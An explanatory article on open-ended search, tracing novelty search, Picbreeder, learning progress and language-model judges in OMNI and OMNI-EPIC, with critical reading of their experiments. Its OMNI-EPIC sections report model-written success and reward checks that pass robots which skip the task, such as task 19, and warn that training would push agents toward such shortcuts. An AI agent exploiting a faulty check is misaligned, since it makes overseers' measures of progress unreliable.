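# Open-ended search with language models as judges of interestingness

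## What is open-ended search, and why does it need a judge?

Open-ended search is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for continually producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final objective. These may be pictures, computer programs, mathematical conjectures or tasks for a simulated robot to practise. Most early methods came from evolutionary computation, which develops solutions by repeated variation and selection, and from artificial life, the effort to reproduce features of living systems in software. Since 2023, a number of researchers have used large language models, which are neural networks that have learned to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, to judge whether a new find is worth keeping or pursuing.

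Most computer search works differently. Somebody first defines a score, and the program looks for whatever scores highest. A program that designs a bridge, for example, might try thousands of variations, keep the lightest one that still carries the load, and stop when it finds nothing lighter. The score determines which of two designs is better, whether the latest change helped, and when the search is finished. Open-ended search has no such score, so it must decide these things another way or leave them undecided.

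The basic loop has four steps: choose, vary, judge and store. Suppose a program draws pictures and adds its finds to an archive, which so far holds a grey disc, some stripes and a blurred oval. The program chooses an item from the archive, say the oval. A generator, the model or procedure that proposes candidates, then makes one copy that is slightly darker and another with two dark spots near the top. The judge rejects the darker copy because it adds little, and accepts the spotted one because it looks a little like a face. Finally, the program stores the face in the archive, where a later round may choose it and turn it into a mask or an owl.

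Nobody asked for a face. The blurred oval was a stepping stone, an earlier find that later leads to something valuable although it may score poorly itself. Much of the enthusiasm for open-ended search rests on the hypothesis that good results are often reached through stepping stones that a sensible score would have thrown away. Choosing, varying and storing are easy to program, but judging is harder because both copies of the oval were new, so novelty alone couldn't determine which to keep.

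### Searching for novelty alone

Artificial life researchers hoped at first that a rich enough simulated world would make a judge unnecessary. In Tierra, an early 1990s system, self-copying programs competed for resources on a virtual computer, and in several runs parasites appeared, then programs immune to them. But Lehman and Stanley recount in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing novelty. Their own method, novelty search, drops the simulated world and rewards novelty directly.

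Novelty search describes each candidate by its behaviour, meaning some set of numbers that the experimenter has decided to record. The score of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours found so far:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$ in the current population and the archive combined. The experimenter chooses $k$ and the distance measure. A candidate whose $\rho$ exceeds a set threshold enters the archive, so later candidates close to it score lower.

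In the main experiment, the candidates are small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. A network's behaviour is the robot's final position, and two behaviours are compared by the squared distance between their positions. With $k = 3$, for example, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest predecessors scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, while a robot that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. The score does not depend on where the exit is.

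For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a score that rewarded finishing close to the exit. The harder of their two mazes has dead ends that lead towards the exit without reaching it. Rewarding closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, no better than picking parents at random (4 of 40), while novelty search solved it in 39 of 40. On the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded in every run, but rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials, 56,334 on average against 18,274.

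Novelty search finds the exit so reliably, despite ignoring it, because the maze's walls limit where a robot can stop. Once robots have ended up in all the nearby corners, the only way to stop somewhere new is to steer better. Lehman and Stanley tested this explanation by removing two outer walls, so that a robot could wander into empty space and finish somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 2 of 100, so going back to an objective didn't help either.

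The open maze is the better guide to searching for pictures, programs or research ideas, because these spaces have few limits. Woolley and Stanley (2012) write in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* that experience has shown novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

Quality diversity, a related family of methods, divides possible results into many kinds and keeps the best-scoring example of each, so a run produces a varied collection instead of a single winner. These methods still need a designer to list the kinds and a way to score quality, so they reduce the problem of judgment but don't remove it.

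### Letting people choose

Picbreeder, a website that opened to the public on 1 August 2007, relied on its visitors as judges (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). Visitors saw 15 images and clicked on the ones they liked, and the site bred the next 15 from those by mutation and crossing. They could publish their results, and anyone else could then branch from a published image. A small network of simple functions, such as sines and bell curves, drew each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Changing the network therefore tended to alter the picture in an orderly way, for instance by bending a symmetrical shape while leaving it symmetrical.

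By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published images, produced by more than 155,000 selections. Branching mattered because it let users continue each other's work after one of them tired. A single user normally gives up after 10 to 20 generations, whereas the average published image had about 151 generations behind it. The images reflected a narrower range of tastes than these totals suggest, since one user published over 2,500 of them. Still, the archive contained recognisable faces, animals and landscapes, although nobody had set an overall goal.

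Picbreeder also shows how much the judging mattered. An image of 500 by 400 pixels in ordinary colour can take some $9.5 \times 10^{1{,}444{,}943}$ forms, and an image with random pixels is just noise. For a fairer comparison, Secretan and colleagues let the site's networks evolve for comparable numbers of generations with random choices in place of human ones, and got pictures with visible structure that resembled nothing familiar. The comparison is an illustration with hand-picked examples, and no one measured the difference, but the two cases differed only in how the images were chosen.

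An explicit target does not replace the visitors either. They had arrived at one well-known image, a skull, in 74 generations. When Woolley and Stanley made that skull the objective of an automatic search with the same algorithm, all 20 attempts, each 30,000 generations long, failed to reproduce it.

People make good judges, but there are not enough of them and they get tired. Woolley and Stanley tried to reduce the human attention needed by letting a person pick promising robots from a screen and leaving most of the exploring to short bursts of novelty search. The combination beat pure novelty search on the deceptive mazes by a factor of three to four. However, the person could also call for ordinary optimization, so we can't attribute the whole gain to human judgment of what is promising. Any such scheme also still needs someone to look at the screen, which makes it impractical for a search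 that must judge hundreds of thousands of candidates.

### Earlier substitutes for human interest

The need for an automatic judge is clear when the search is over tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household agent that could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Every arrangement is new and learnable, but almost none is worth learning. Researchers had tried several ways to tell a program which novelties deserve attention.

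The first hand-written judges of interestingness came from mathematics. AM, a program of the 1970s, built new mathematical concepts out of old ones using a large body of hand-written rules of thumb. Some rules directed it towards fruitful topics, and others rated its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness". Graffiti and HR, later programs that proposed conjectures, also depended on hand-written criteria. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh) surveys five such programs and looks for what their estimates of interest have in common. AM worked at first, but got into trouble when its discoveries opened up new fields, because each field needed new rules and the program could not come up with good ones. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) draws the same lesson from the whole line of work, that the rules,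 often hundreds of them, brought early progress but scaled badly and did not carry over to other domains.

Distance measures need far fewer rules, and novelty search is the clearest case, but the designer's opinions still shape the description of behaviour. That description has to come from prior knowledge of the system and the task, as *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) points out, and *Agent Spaces* (2021) treats the subjectivity of the choice as a flaw that compromises the method. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by how far it finished from the exit, instead of where it finished, the success rate of novelty search on the hard maze fell from 39 in 40 to 11 in 40. Robots in opposite corners could now count as the same, so the search missed some useful stepping stones. A measure can also place trivial variants far apart, and a search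 that maximizes it will tend to find those variants.

A third approach measures the learner instead of the product. An agent keeps a model of its surroundings and gets a reward whenever the model's predictions are wrong, on the theory that surprise means there is something left to learn. The standard objection is that an agent watching a television that shows random noise can never learn to predict the next frame, so it keeps getting rewards and has no reason to look at anything else.

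Learning progress, which measures how fast an agent's success rate on a task is changing, avoids the television problem. Tasks that the agent always fails or has already mastered show no change, while a task on which success has just climbed from 20 to 50 per cent scores well. A program that trains on the tasks with the most progress will therefore stay near the edge of the agent's abilities, which is an advance on chasing surprise. But it doesn't solve the silverware problem, as Zhang and colleagues stress, because the agent really does improve at each new arrangement and there is always another one. Learning progress can show that a task is currently learnable, but not whether the skill is worth having.

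### Whose interest?

All of these measures look for interest in the object or in the learner's statistics. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, looks for it in the observer instead. The paper defines a system as open-ended from an observer's perspective if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

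The observer watches the products arrive one at a time and keeps a statistical model of them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing only the first $t$. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer stopped learning at any moment, something harder to predict would always lie further ahead. The system is learnable if

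$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that a longer history always makes a later product easier to predict.

Requiring both novelty and learnability rules out the television. An observer of pure noise gradually learns that it is uniform, after which no frame is harder to predict than another and novelty ends. If somebody keeps switching the set to arbitrary channels, the surprises continue, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. Some earlier definitions did not require learnability. Hughes and colleagues discuss one from 2023 that required only that a later item be new from the observer's perspective, and they note that their own definition can exclude white noise.

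Interestingness enters the formulas through the choice of $\ell$, since the observer decides which features of a product count when a prediction goes wrong. Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering could, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge might find nothing new in them. The answer also depends on the time limit, because no one can watch a system forever. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, kept producing novelty for a human observer for about a month of training before it began to level off, so it counts as open-ended only over that period.

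Later work has adopted the definition, including *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which places many current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. Nobody seems to regard any current system as fully open-ended. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) calls creating credibly open-ended artificial systems an open problem.

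If the observer in this definition is a human, the program needs a stand-in for human interest that it can consult at every step of the search. Zhang and colleagues proposed using language models. They argued that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so models trained on enormous quantities of this writing have already absorbed human notions of interest. A researcher can describe in plain words what an agent can already do and ask the model which new tasks would be interesting to learn next, without having to define "interesting".

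The argument gives a reason to expect good judgment from language models, but it is not evidence that they have it. Hughes and colleagues repeat the claim that such models capture human notions of interestingness, but they cite OMNI for it, so their agreement adds little independent support. The training text also doesn't match the task well, because much of what people write about interesting things concerns finished ones, such as a theorem or a famous picture, whereas a judge inside a search mostly evaluates unfinished candidates and has to predict what they may lead to.

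### Scorers and judges

An exact scorer is a program that always returns the same, correct score for a given candidate. Examples include a software test suite and a proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal proof. A judge is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, that decides whether a candidate is interesting, meaning roughly that it is new and worth having or learning. The judge estimates something that has no agreed correct value, and it may give the same candidate a different verdict the next time.

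Exact scorers are also limited, because they can establish that a new construction beats the old record, but someone must first decide that the record is worth beating. Mishra and colleagues point to three systems from Google DeepMind: FunSearch, which improved bounds on a problem in combinatorics; AlphaTensor, which found better ways to multiply matrices; and AlphaEvolve, which improved a bound on how many equal spheres can touch a central one. All three depended on targets that people had posed or on carefully designed heuristics.

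The judge can pick the problems and leave the answers to a scorer only where an exact scorer exists, and in many domains none does. No program can return the correct value of a picture, a research idea or a new task for a robot, so the judge must also do everything that the score did for the bridge designer. It has to rank candidates and detect when a change is an improvement. Over a long run, it must also detect when the archive has stopped gaining anything of value, and keep its standards steady while a generator produces candidate after candidate for it to assess. Which of these jobs can a judge do?

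## How does OMNI choose what an agent should learn next?

OMNI uses its judge for only one of these jobs, rejecting tasks. Zhang and colleagues released the system in June 2023. It trains an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and gets a reward when it completes its current task. Whenever a task ends, a program picks the next one, usually from a long list, and a bad choice wastes the agent's practice. OMNI chooses by multiplying two numbers for each task. The first is learning progress, which comes from the agent's record of successes and failures. The second reflects a language model's judgment of whether the task is interesting, given what the agent can already do. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3 in the first experiments and GPT-4 in the last.

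### Measuring learning progress

Before OMNI, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI developed the learning-progress half of its method for agents that had to collect any of 107 items on command in the video game Minecraft (*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, 2021).

Choosing tasks whose success rates are changing avoids a problem with a simpler method, which is to practise tasks the agent completes about half the time because they are neither impossible nor already mastered. A success rate can stay at a middling level even after the agent has mastered the task. For example, jungle planks exist only in the jungle, so an agent that starts there in 20 per cent of games can never succeed more than 20 per cent of the time. The simpler method would keep assigning this task, whereas a method that tracks changes would stop once the success rate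 levelled off.

Change is hard to measure, though, because the program never sees the agent's true chance of success. It sees only wins and losses, so the difference between any two readings is partly luck. Suppose it takes two readings a time $\Delta t$ apart, each from $n$ attempts, and divides the difference by $\Delta t$. Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the expected squared error of this estimate, which for small gaps is roughly

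$$E \approx \frac{2v}{n(\Delta t)^2} + \left(\frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $v$ is the variance of a single attempt and $c$ is the curvature of the true success curve. The first term is the noise, which shrinks as the gap between readings widens. The second is the error from treating a curve as a straight line, which grows with the gap. The estimate is therefore mostly noise when the gap is very short, and it misses recent changes when the gap is very long.

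Their solution uses every past reading instead of two. After each round of testing yields a success rate $s$, the program updates two running averages:

$$p_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{fast}}, \qquad p_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow \alpha\, p_{\text{fast}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{slow}}$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest reading counts. Because $p_{\text{slow}}$ is an average of an average, it lags behind $p_{\text{fast}}$. The two move apart when the success rate changes and come back together when it settles. Learning progress is the gap between them after a reweighting:

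$$LP = |f(p_{\text{fast}}) - f(p_{\text{slow}})|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{(1-p_\theta)\,p}{p + p_\theta(1-2p)}, \qquad p_\theta = 0.1$$

The function $f$ stretches differences between small probabilities. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes about 0.19, while one from 0.6 to 0.7 becomes about 0.02. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent to learn many tasks rather than perfect a few, so early gains on a new task should count for more than further gains on an old one. The stretching also partly offsets the delay that averaging introduces.

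For example, suppose an agent has never made a stone pickaxe and then, at the next test, succeeds half the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $p_{\text{fast}}$ becomes 0.05 and $p_{\text{slow}}$ becomes 0.005. The difference is only 0.045, but after reweighting it is about 0.28, so the program will soon assign the task more often. If the agent's success rate then stays at one half, both averages gradually rise to 0.5 and learning progress falls to zero, even though the agent still fails half its attempts.

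The absolute value in the formula means that losses count as much as gains. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only gains, their agents went through cycles of forgetting. An agent that got better at collecting saplings would get more practice on the surface, which improved its other surface skills and led to more practice on those too. Meanwhile it forgot how to find things underground, and the formula didn't increase practice on those skills as they declined. Counting losses prevents this, because a skill that is slipping gets more practice. With losses counted, the agent learned to obtain 82 of the 107 items, against about 70 when the program chose tasks at random and kept the same exploration bonus. These figures come from single runs, since each took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

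The last step turns learning progress into sampling probabilities. The program subtracts the average across all tasks from each task's progress, divides by the standard deviation and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. It then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. Tasks with the most progress get most of the practice, but the curve flattens at the top, so one or two tasks can't get all of it.

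### What the judge adds

Choosing tasks by learning progress can still lead an agent to practice trivial variations of what it already knows. An agent that can collect one piece of wood will soon improve at collecting seven, and then eight, and it will be given practice time on each of these tasks because it is improving.

OMNI therefore has the model sort the task list into interesting and boring tasks. It starts with the task that has the highest success rate and asks the model which of the others are still interesting for an agent that does this one well. It removes the boring ones, then repeats the process with the next most successful task that remains. This order makes sense because the simplest version of a task usually has the highest success rate, so "collect wood" is likely to come up before "collect 7 wood", and the longer version is the one removed.

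Each task's sampling weight is then multiplied by 1 if the model called it interesting and by 0.001 if it called it boring, and the program rescales the weights to sum to one. Take an agent with three tasks and these weights from learning progress:

| Task | Weight from learning progress | Verdict | Weight after the verdict | Chance of being sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect wood | 0.2 | interesting | 0.2 | 40.0% |
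| collect 7 wood | 0.5 | boring | 0.0005 | 0.1% |
| make stone pickaxe | 0.3 | interesting | 0.3 | 59.9% |

Before the language model judged which tasks were interesting, the agent would have spent half of its practice collecting seven pieces of wood. Afterwards, OMNI picks that task about once in a thousand times, and the agent spends most of its time on the pickaxe task.

The judge gives the pickaxe and the wood the same factor of 1, so the three-to-two ratio of their weights comes entirely from learning progress. Because the factor never exceeds 1, the judge can veto a task but cannot push the agent towards a promising one on which it is making no progress.

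Wrongly labelling a task as boring could still do harm. If the model had labelled the pickaxe boring instead, the pickaxe's chance of being chosen would have fallen to about 0.04 per cent, and in the game that Zhang and colleagues used, an agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron. Blocking a useful task can keep the agent from learning everything that depends on it, at least until the model sorts the list again, which is worse than the practice wasted when a boring task gets through.

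### The results in Crafter and BabyAI

That game is Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and places objects. Zhang and colleagues drew up three groups of tasks for it. Fifteen were interesting, such as "collect coal" and "make iron pickaxe". Another 90 were boring versions of the same tasks with a number attached, such as "collect 9 coal". The remaining thousand or so were impossible and served as distractions.

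*Syllabus*, a library of training methods by outside researchers, describes the procedure (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024). An agent has 1,500 steps to complete as many assigned tasks as it can, with at most 300 steps per task. It gains a point for each task it completes and loses one for each task it fails to finish in time.

With GPT-3 as the judge, the agents learned 82 tasks. They learned 55 with learning progress alone and 4 with uniform sampling, which gives every task the same chance. Uniform sampling did poorly because more than 90 per cent of the tasks were impossible, so the agents spent most of their practice on those. Learning progress filters out the impossible tasks by itself, so the judge accounts for the increase from 55 to 82.

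Only 15 tasks were interesting, so at least 67 of the 82 tasks that the agents learned with the judge's help were on the boring list. The judge reduced practice on these repeats, yet the agents learned more of them. This is probably because an agent that can reliably find and mine one piece of coal needs to learn little more to mine nine. Skipping the repeats probably also let the agent move on to new tools, each of which brought more repeats within reach.

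This is good evidence that filtering saves time when an agent that has learned a task needs almost no extra training to do its variants. In a domain where the variants need more training, for instance because doing something ten times in a row takes planning that doing it once does not, the same filter might leave the agent unable to do them.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second comparison in BabyAI, a grid of simulated rooms where an agent follows short written instructions such as going to a door or picking up a ball. The agents learned 8 tasks with OMNI, 4 with learning progress alone and 1 with uniform sampling. The three methods ranked in the same order as in Crafter, but the numbers are much smaller, so a difference of one or two tasks would matter more.

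### How hard was the judge's job?

Judging which tasks were interesting was easy in Crafter. The boring tasks were designed to be boring, and a one-line rule that discards any task asking for more than one of something would separate them perfectly from the 15 interesting ones. The worked examples in the Crafter prompt also marked repeats as boring, so GPT-3 only had to apply this pattern to other materials and tools, which is much easier than learning human notions of interest from its training text.

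In a further test that supports this reading, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a filter based on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place sentences of similar meaning close together. The filter can detect only that two task descriptions are alike, not whether a task is worth learning. It did as well as GPT-3 on the plain repeats, so those results give no reason to prefer a language model to a measure of similarity.

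Two variants of the experiment made the boring tasks harder to recognise. In one, the boring tasks were compounds of simpler tasks, and the embedding filter fell behind GPT-3, presumably because a judge has to recognise that a compound contains nothing new even though its description doesn't closely match either of its parts. This is the best evidence in the Crafter experiments that the language model does more than match similar phrases.

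The other variant reworded tasks with synonyms. For example, "collect wood" might become "gather wood". This is a reasonable test of learning progress as a measure, because the agent may have to learn which skill the unfamiliar words refer to, and its success rate then climbs as if it were learning a new skill. If the judge identifies the words as synonyms, it can reject the task. Still, both variants present old tasks in a different form, and Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which tasks were old.

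Because the researchers had written the lists, they could also build a perfect judge, which looks up whether a task belongs to the interesting group, and train agents with it for comparison. If the GPT-3 agents do worse than the agents with the perfect judge, the difference is due to GPT-3's wrong verdicts. Anything the perfect judge's agents fail to learn is due to the agent itself, the training time or the sampling method.

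The comparison is useful for those purposes, but "perfect" here means agreement with a list that sorts tasks by whether they are repeats. It can't show whether the list identifies what is worth learning. It also doesn't test the judgment an open-ended search needs most, which is choosing between two new tasks.

The judge also had no part in deciding whether the agent succeeded. The game tracks the agent's inventory, so it could score tasks such as collecting coal exactly, both for the reward and for the final count. The judge therefore could not inflate its own results, which makes the comparison between the three sampling methods trustworthy. But the experiments test a judge only in a system that already has reliable scores, and many of the searches that most need a judge have no such scores.

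### Does the filter help other methods?

OMNI's gain is measured relative to learning progress, so it depends on how good a baseline learning progress is. Sullivan and colleagues first tested their own version of OMNI in the original training code for Crafter, and its learning curves matched those of the original. They then tried a simpler rule that samples each task in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current success rate. This product peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, falls to 0.09 when $p = 0.9$, and is zero for a task that the agent always fails or always completes.

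The jungle planks example is an argument against this kind of rule, yet the rule did significantly better than learning progress in Crafter. Sullivan and colleagues also added OMNI's language-model filter to two versions of the rule, but it improved neither.

One possible explanation is that the simple rule already filters out many of the tasks that the judge would. Once an agent can collect coal, its success rate on "collect 2 coal" should rise quickly towards one, and the rule then drops the task. Learning progress at first gives the task more practice because of that quick rise. If so, the judge helped in the original experiment partly by correcting a weakness of learning progress. Crafter may also favour both methods. Sullivan and colleagues suspect that such methods perform at their best there because mastering one task immediately makes the next one learnable.

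They did not test OMNI in their other three environments, where tasks vary by map or by seed, an arbitrary number from which the game generates a level. The seed alone doesn't show whether a level is interesting, and there is no obvious way to describe an arbitrary level to a language model. OMNI's judge works only where tasks have descriptions that convey what makes them worth learning.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that methods combining learning progress with a model's judgments find tasks that are valuable individually, but do not model how training on one task affects learning on others. In Crafter, this stepping-stone effect explains most of what the agents achieved. A stone pickaxe is worth making because it lets the agent mine iron, but a judge may approve it simply because making it differs from collecting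 wood. Both reasons favor the same tasks in Crafter, where almost every new tool makes another task possible, but they might not in other environments.

### Tasks without a list

Crafter and BabyAI have a fixed set of tasks, so in those experiments OMNI can choose the order of practice but can't add new tasks. The last experiment uses AI2-THOR, a three-dimensional simulator of household rooms, where the number of possible tasks has no obvious limit. GPT-4 proposes the tasks and writes the code that checks whether the agent has completed each one. For a task such as putting an apple in a bowl, that code would read the objects' positions from the simulator and return success or failure.

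This setting is much closer to that of the household agent that could spend forever rearranging silverware. A newly proposed task has no record of successes and failures, so there is no learning progress to multiply by, and the first choice of task depends on the language model's judgment of what would be both learnable and worth learning. There are also no lists like those that made a perfect judge possible in Crafter, so nobody can count GPT-4's mistaken choices.

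A program still checks whether the agent has completed the task, and it gives the same answer every time, which keeps the reward consistent. But the model that proposed the task now writes that program too. If GPT-4 writes a check that an agent can satisfy without doing the task, the agent's success rate will rise and it will appear to be making progress. Still, unlike a fixed list, this approach lets a run reach tasks nobody thought of beforehand. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) builds on it by having the model write the code for the environments as well.

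## How does OMNI-EPIC invent its own tasks and score its own progress?

Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune released *OMNI-EPIC* in 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2025. In OMNI's household experiment, GPT-4 proposed tasks in a simulator with ready-made rooms and objects. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model also writes each task's world, as a Python program for the physics simulator PyBullet. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can stand still, move forwards or backwards, turn either way and jump. It can push objects but can't pick them up.

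Faldor and colleagues' long-term aim is what they call Darwin Completeness, the potential to generate any possible learning environment. They acknowledge that a system tied to one simulator falls short of this, but OMNI-EPIC's tasks no longer come from a list or a few adjustable settings.

### One task from proposal to archive

Each run starts from three seed tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. In the run that Faldor and colleagues document most fully, task 4 combines one of these seeds with a task found after the seeds.

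The program begins each round by picking an archived task at random and retrieving the tasks most similar to it, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings of each task's description and code. For task 4, the retrieved examples included the bridge with gaps and task 1, a bridge whose segments rise and fall.

The generator, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, reads these examples and describes a new task in words. It is prompted for a task that is interesting and learnable, given the robot's record. Here it proposed a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and moving segments. OMNI calculated learning progress from success rates, whereas in OMNI-EPIC the generator estimates what is learnable from the lists of successes and failures.

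Claude 3 Opus then turns the description into a program. The code builds the scene, moves the segments, calculates the reward and ends the attempt if the robot falls. A separate function checks whether the robot has succeeded. For task 4, the program lays out six three-metre segments with one-metre gaps, and rewards the robot for staying up and getting closer to the far platform. If a program doesn't compile, the system sends the error message back to the model, which gets up to five tries to fix the code before the system drops the task.

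The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The generator saw only a handful of earlier tasks, so it may have repeated one it didn't see. The judge's prompt counts a task as interesting if it meets any one of five criteria: it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful to people. A near-copy of an old task could therefore pass because it is fun to watch.

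If the judge accepts the task, the system trains an agent on it for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. Each task gets its own agent, which starts from the trained network of the most similar task already learned. For task 4, that network came from the agent that had crossed the moving bridge.

Finally, the success code checks whether the agent completed the task. If it did, as on task 4, the task enters the archive as learned. If not, a model can revise the task once, perhaps by changing the reward or simplifying the world. For example, task 12 scattered ten obstacles at random and ended the attempt at the first collision. After the agent failed, task 13 placed nine obstacles on a grid with room to pass and gave only a small penalty for a collision. If the agent still fails, the task enters the archive as failed, and the generator can learn from it. After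 an agent failed to push a box across a moving bridge, later tasks with moving platforms left out the pushing.

### Two hundred tasks without training

Training takes an hour per task, so Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 iterations without training. They left out tasks whose code didn't run and assumed that the agent learned all the others.

None of the seed tasks had moving scenery, but the run produced moving platforms, buttons, levers, a dodgeball arena and a restaurant where the robot must clear tables. The tasks formed clusters around kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing difficult ground. Some clusters consist of variations on the same task. In several tasks, the robot must fetch something and bring it back, either outdoors within ten minutes, through connected rooms within five, or over two levels joined by a ramp within three. Longer runs would be needed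 to judge how much variety such variations add.

The published prompt lists grabbing, carrying and stacking objects as things the robot can't do, and forbids tasks that need these skills. The 200 tasks nevertheless include picking up bricks, metal and planks on a building site, carrying a heavy ball home, and stacking dishes. If agents had attempted these tasks, they would probably have failed, and the failures would have steered the generator toward other tasks. Because this run assumed success, the tasks counted as learned and became examples for later ones. The run therefore shows what the models can think up without feedback from failed attempts.

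The building-site code also departs from its description. It counts a brick as picked up when the robot touches it, and as delivered when the brick then touches the right bin. The excavator is supposed to swing its arm, but in the code it is a sphere moving in a circle. The task descriptions therefore make the archive seem richer than its programs are.

### Five runs with training

Faldor and colleagues ran the full loop, including training, five times. In the run they show in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1 task as uninteresting. The five runs started with the same seeds but produced noticeably different tasks.

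The success code decides what counts as learned, so its accuracy matters more than that of any other part of the evaluation. In a test of this accuracy, 50 participants watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and judged whether the robot had succeeded. Their answers agreed with the code 72.7 per cent of the time.

That agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If the videos had the same mix of outcomes as the documented run, where about 73 per cent of the trained tasks counted as learned, viewers who said yes equally often but at random would still have agreed with the code about 60 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The rate also doesn't show whether disagreements arose because the code passed failures, the code failed successes, or the viewers were careless.

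The published programs contain errors in both directions:

- Task 19 asks the robot to push a cube into a target zone. The function that should measure the cube's distance from the zone measures the robot's distance instead, so a robot that drives into the zone without the cube passes.
- Task 25 asks the robot to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The code returns success if the robot touches the wall at all.
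- Task 4 requires the robot to reach the far platform, which is three metres long. The code uses the platform's thickness where it needed the length, so the robot must come within 25 centimetres of the centre.

The success function is less open to exploitation than the reward function because the agent doesn't train on it, as Faldor and colleagues argue. But the same model writes both functions from the same description, so both can contain the same mistake. In task 19, the reward function also gives the robot credit for entering the zone without the cube, and in task 25 it adds a bonus for touching the wall. Training would then push the agent towards the behaviour that the success function wrongly accepts.

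A vision-language model that watched the robot might catch such errors. Faldor and colleagues tried this but relied on code because the models of 2024 were not accurate enough.

### What the archive and the judge add

Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions to find out which parts matter. One has no archive, so the generator isn't given earlier tasks. The other keeps the archive but removes interestingness from the generator's prompt and skips the judge. They call this version "Learning Progress Only", although, like the full system, it estimates learnability by prompt and doesn't measure progress.

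For the long runs without training, the OMNI-EPIC paper compares the versions by cell coverage, the number of regions of a map that their tasks occupy. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, gives each task a position on the map by reducing the embeddings of the tasks' descriptions and code to the two directions in which the tasks of all versions differ most. The program divides the map into a grid, 50 by 50 in the main comparison, and counts the cells that contain at least one task.

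A run of 200 tasks can fill at most about 8 per cent of 2,500 cells, so this measure shows how rarely two tasks land close together, not how much of the space of possible tasks the system has explored. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than both reduced versions, and the ranking held for coarser grids.

The evidence is weaker than the reported significance (p < 0.05, by a rank test) suggests, because each version had only three runs. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only one puts all three OMNI-EPIC runs on top, so an exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05 even when the groups separate perfectly. The reported figure presumably comes from an approximation that is unreliable for such small samples. In the shorter runs with training, the differences in coverage were in the same direction but weren't always significant.

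The version without an archive may also have been a weak baseline. The experiments ran the generator at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's output. At that setting, a generator that gets much the same prompt every round will tend to repeat itself. The result therefore shows that the system needs some changing input, and the archive is one way to supply it.

The comparison without interestingness removed two things at once, so it doesn't isolate the judge's effect. In the documented run, the judge rejected only 1 of 23 tasks. If that rate is typical, most of the benefit probably comes from asking the generator for interesting tasks.

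Further ablations, which are experiments that remove one part at a time, looked at the generator's other inputs. The paper shows one run for each of these changes to set against the 16 tasks learned in the documented run:

| Change to the system | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| None (the documented run) | 16 |
| Examples drawn at random from the archive instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
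| No mention of learnability in the generator's prompt | 0 |

Without the failed examples, the generator proposed tasks similar to ones that agents had already failed. The zero in the last row suggests that selecting interesting tasks doesn't help a learner unless something also keeps the tasks within reach. However, the new prompt also included a request for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which the normal prompt doesn't contain and which may have caused some of the failures.

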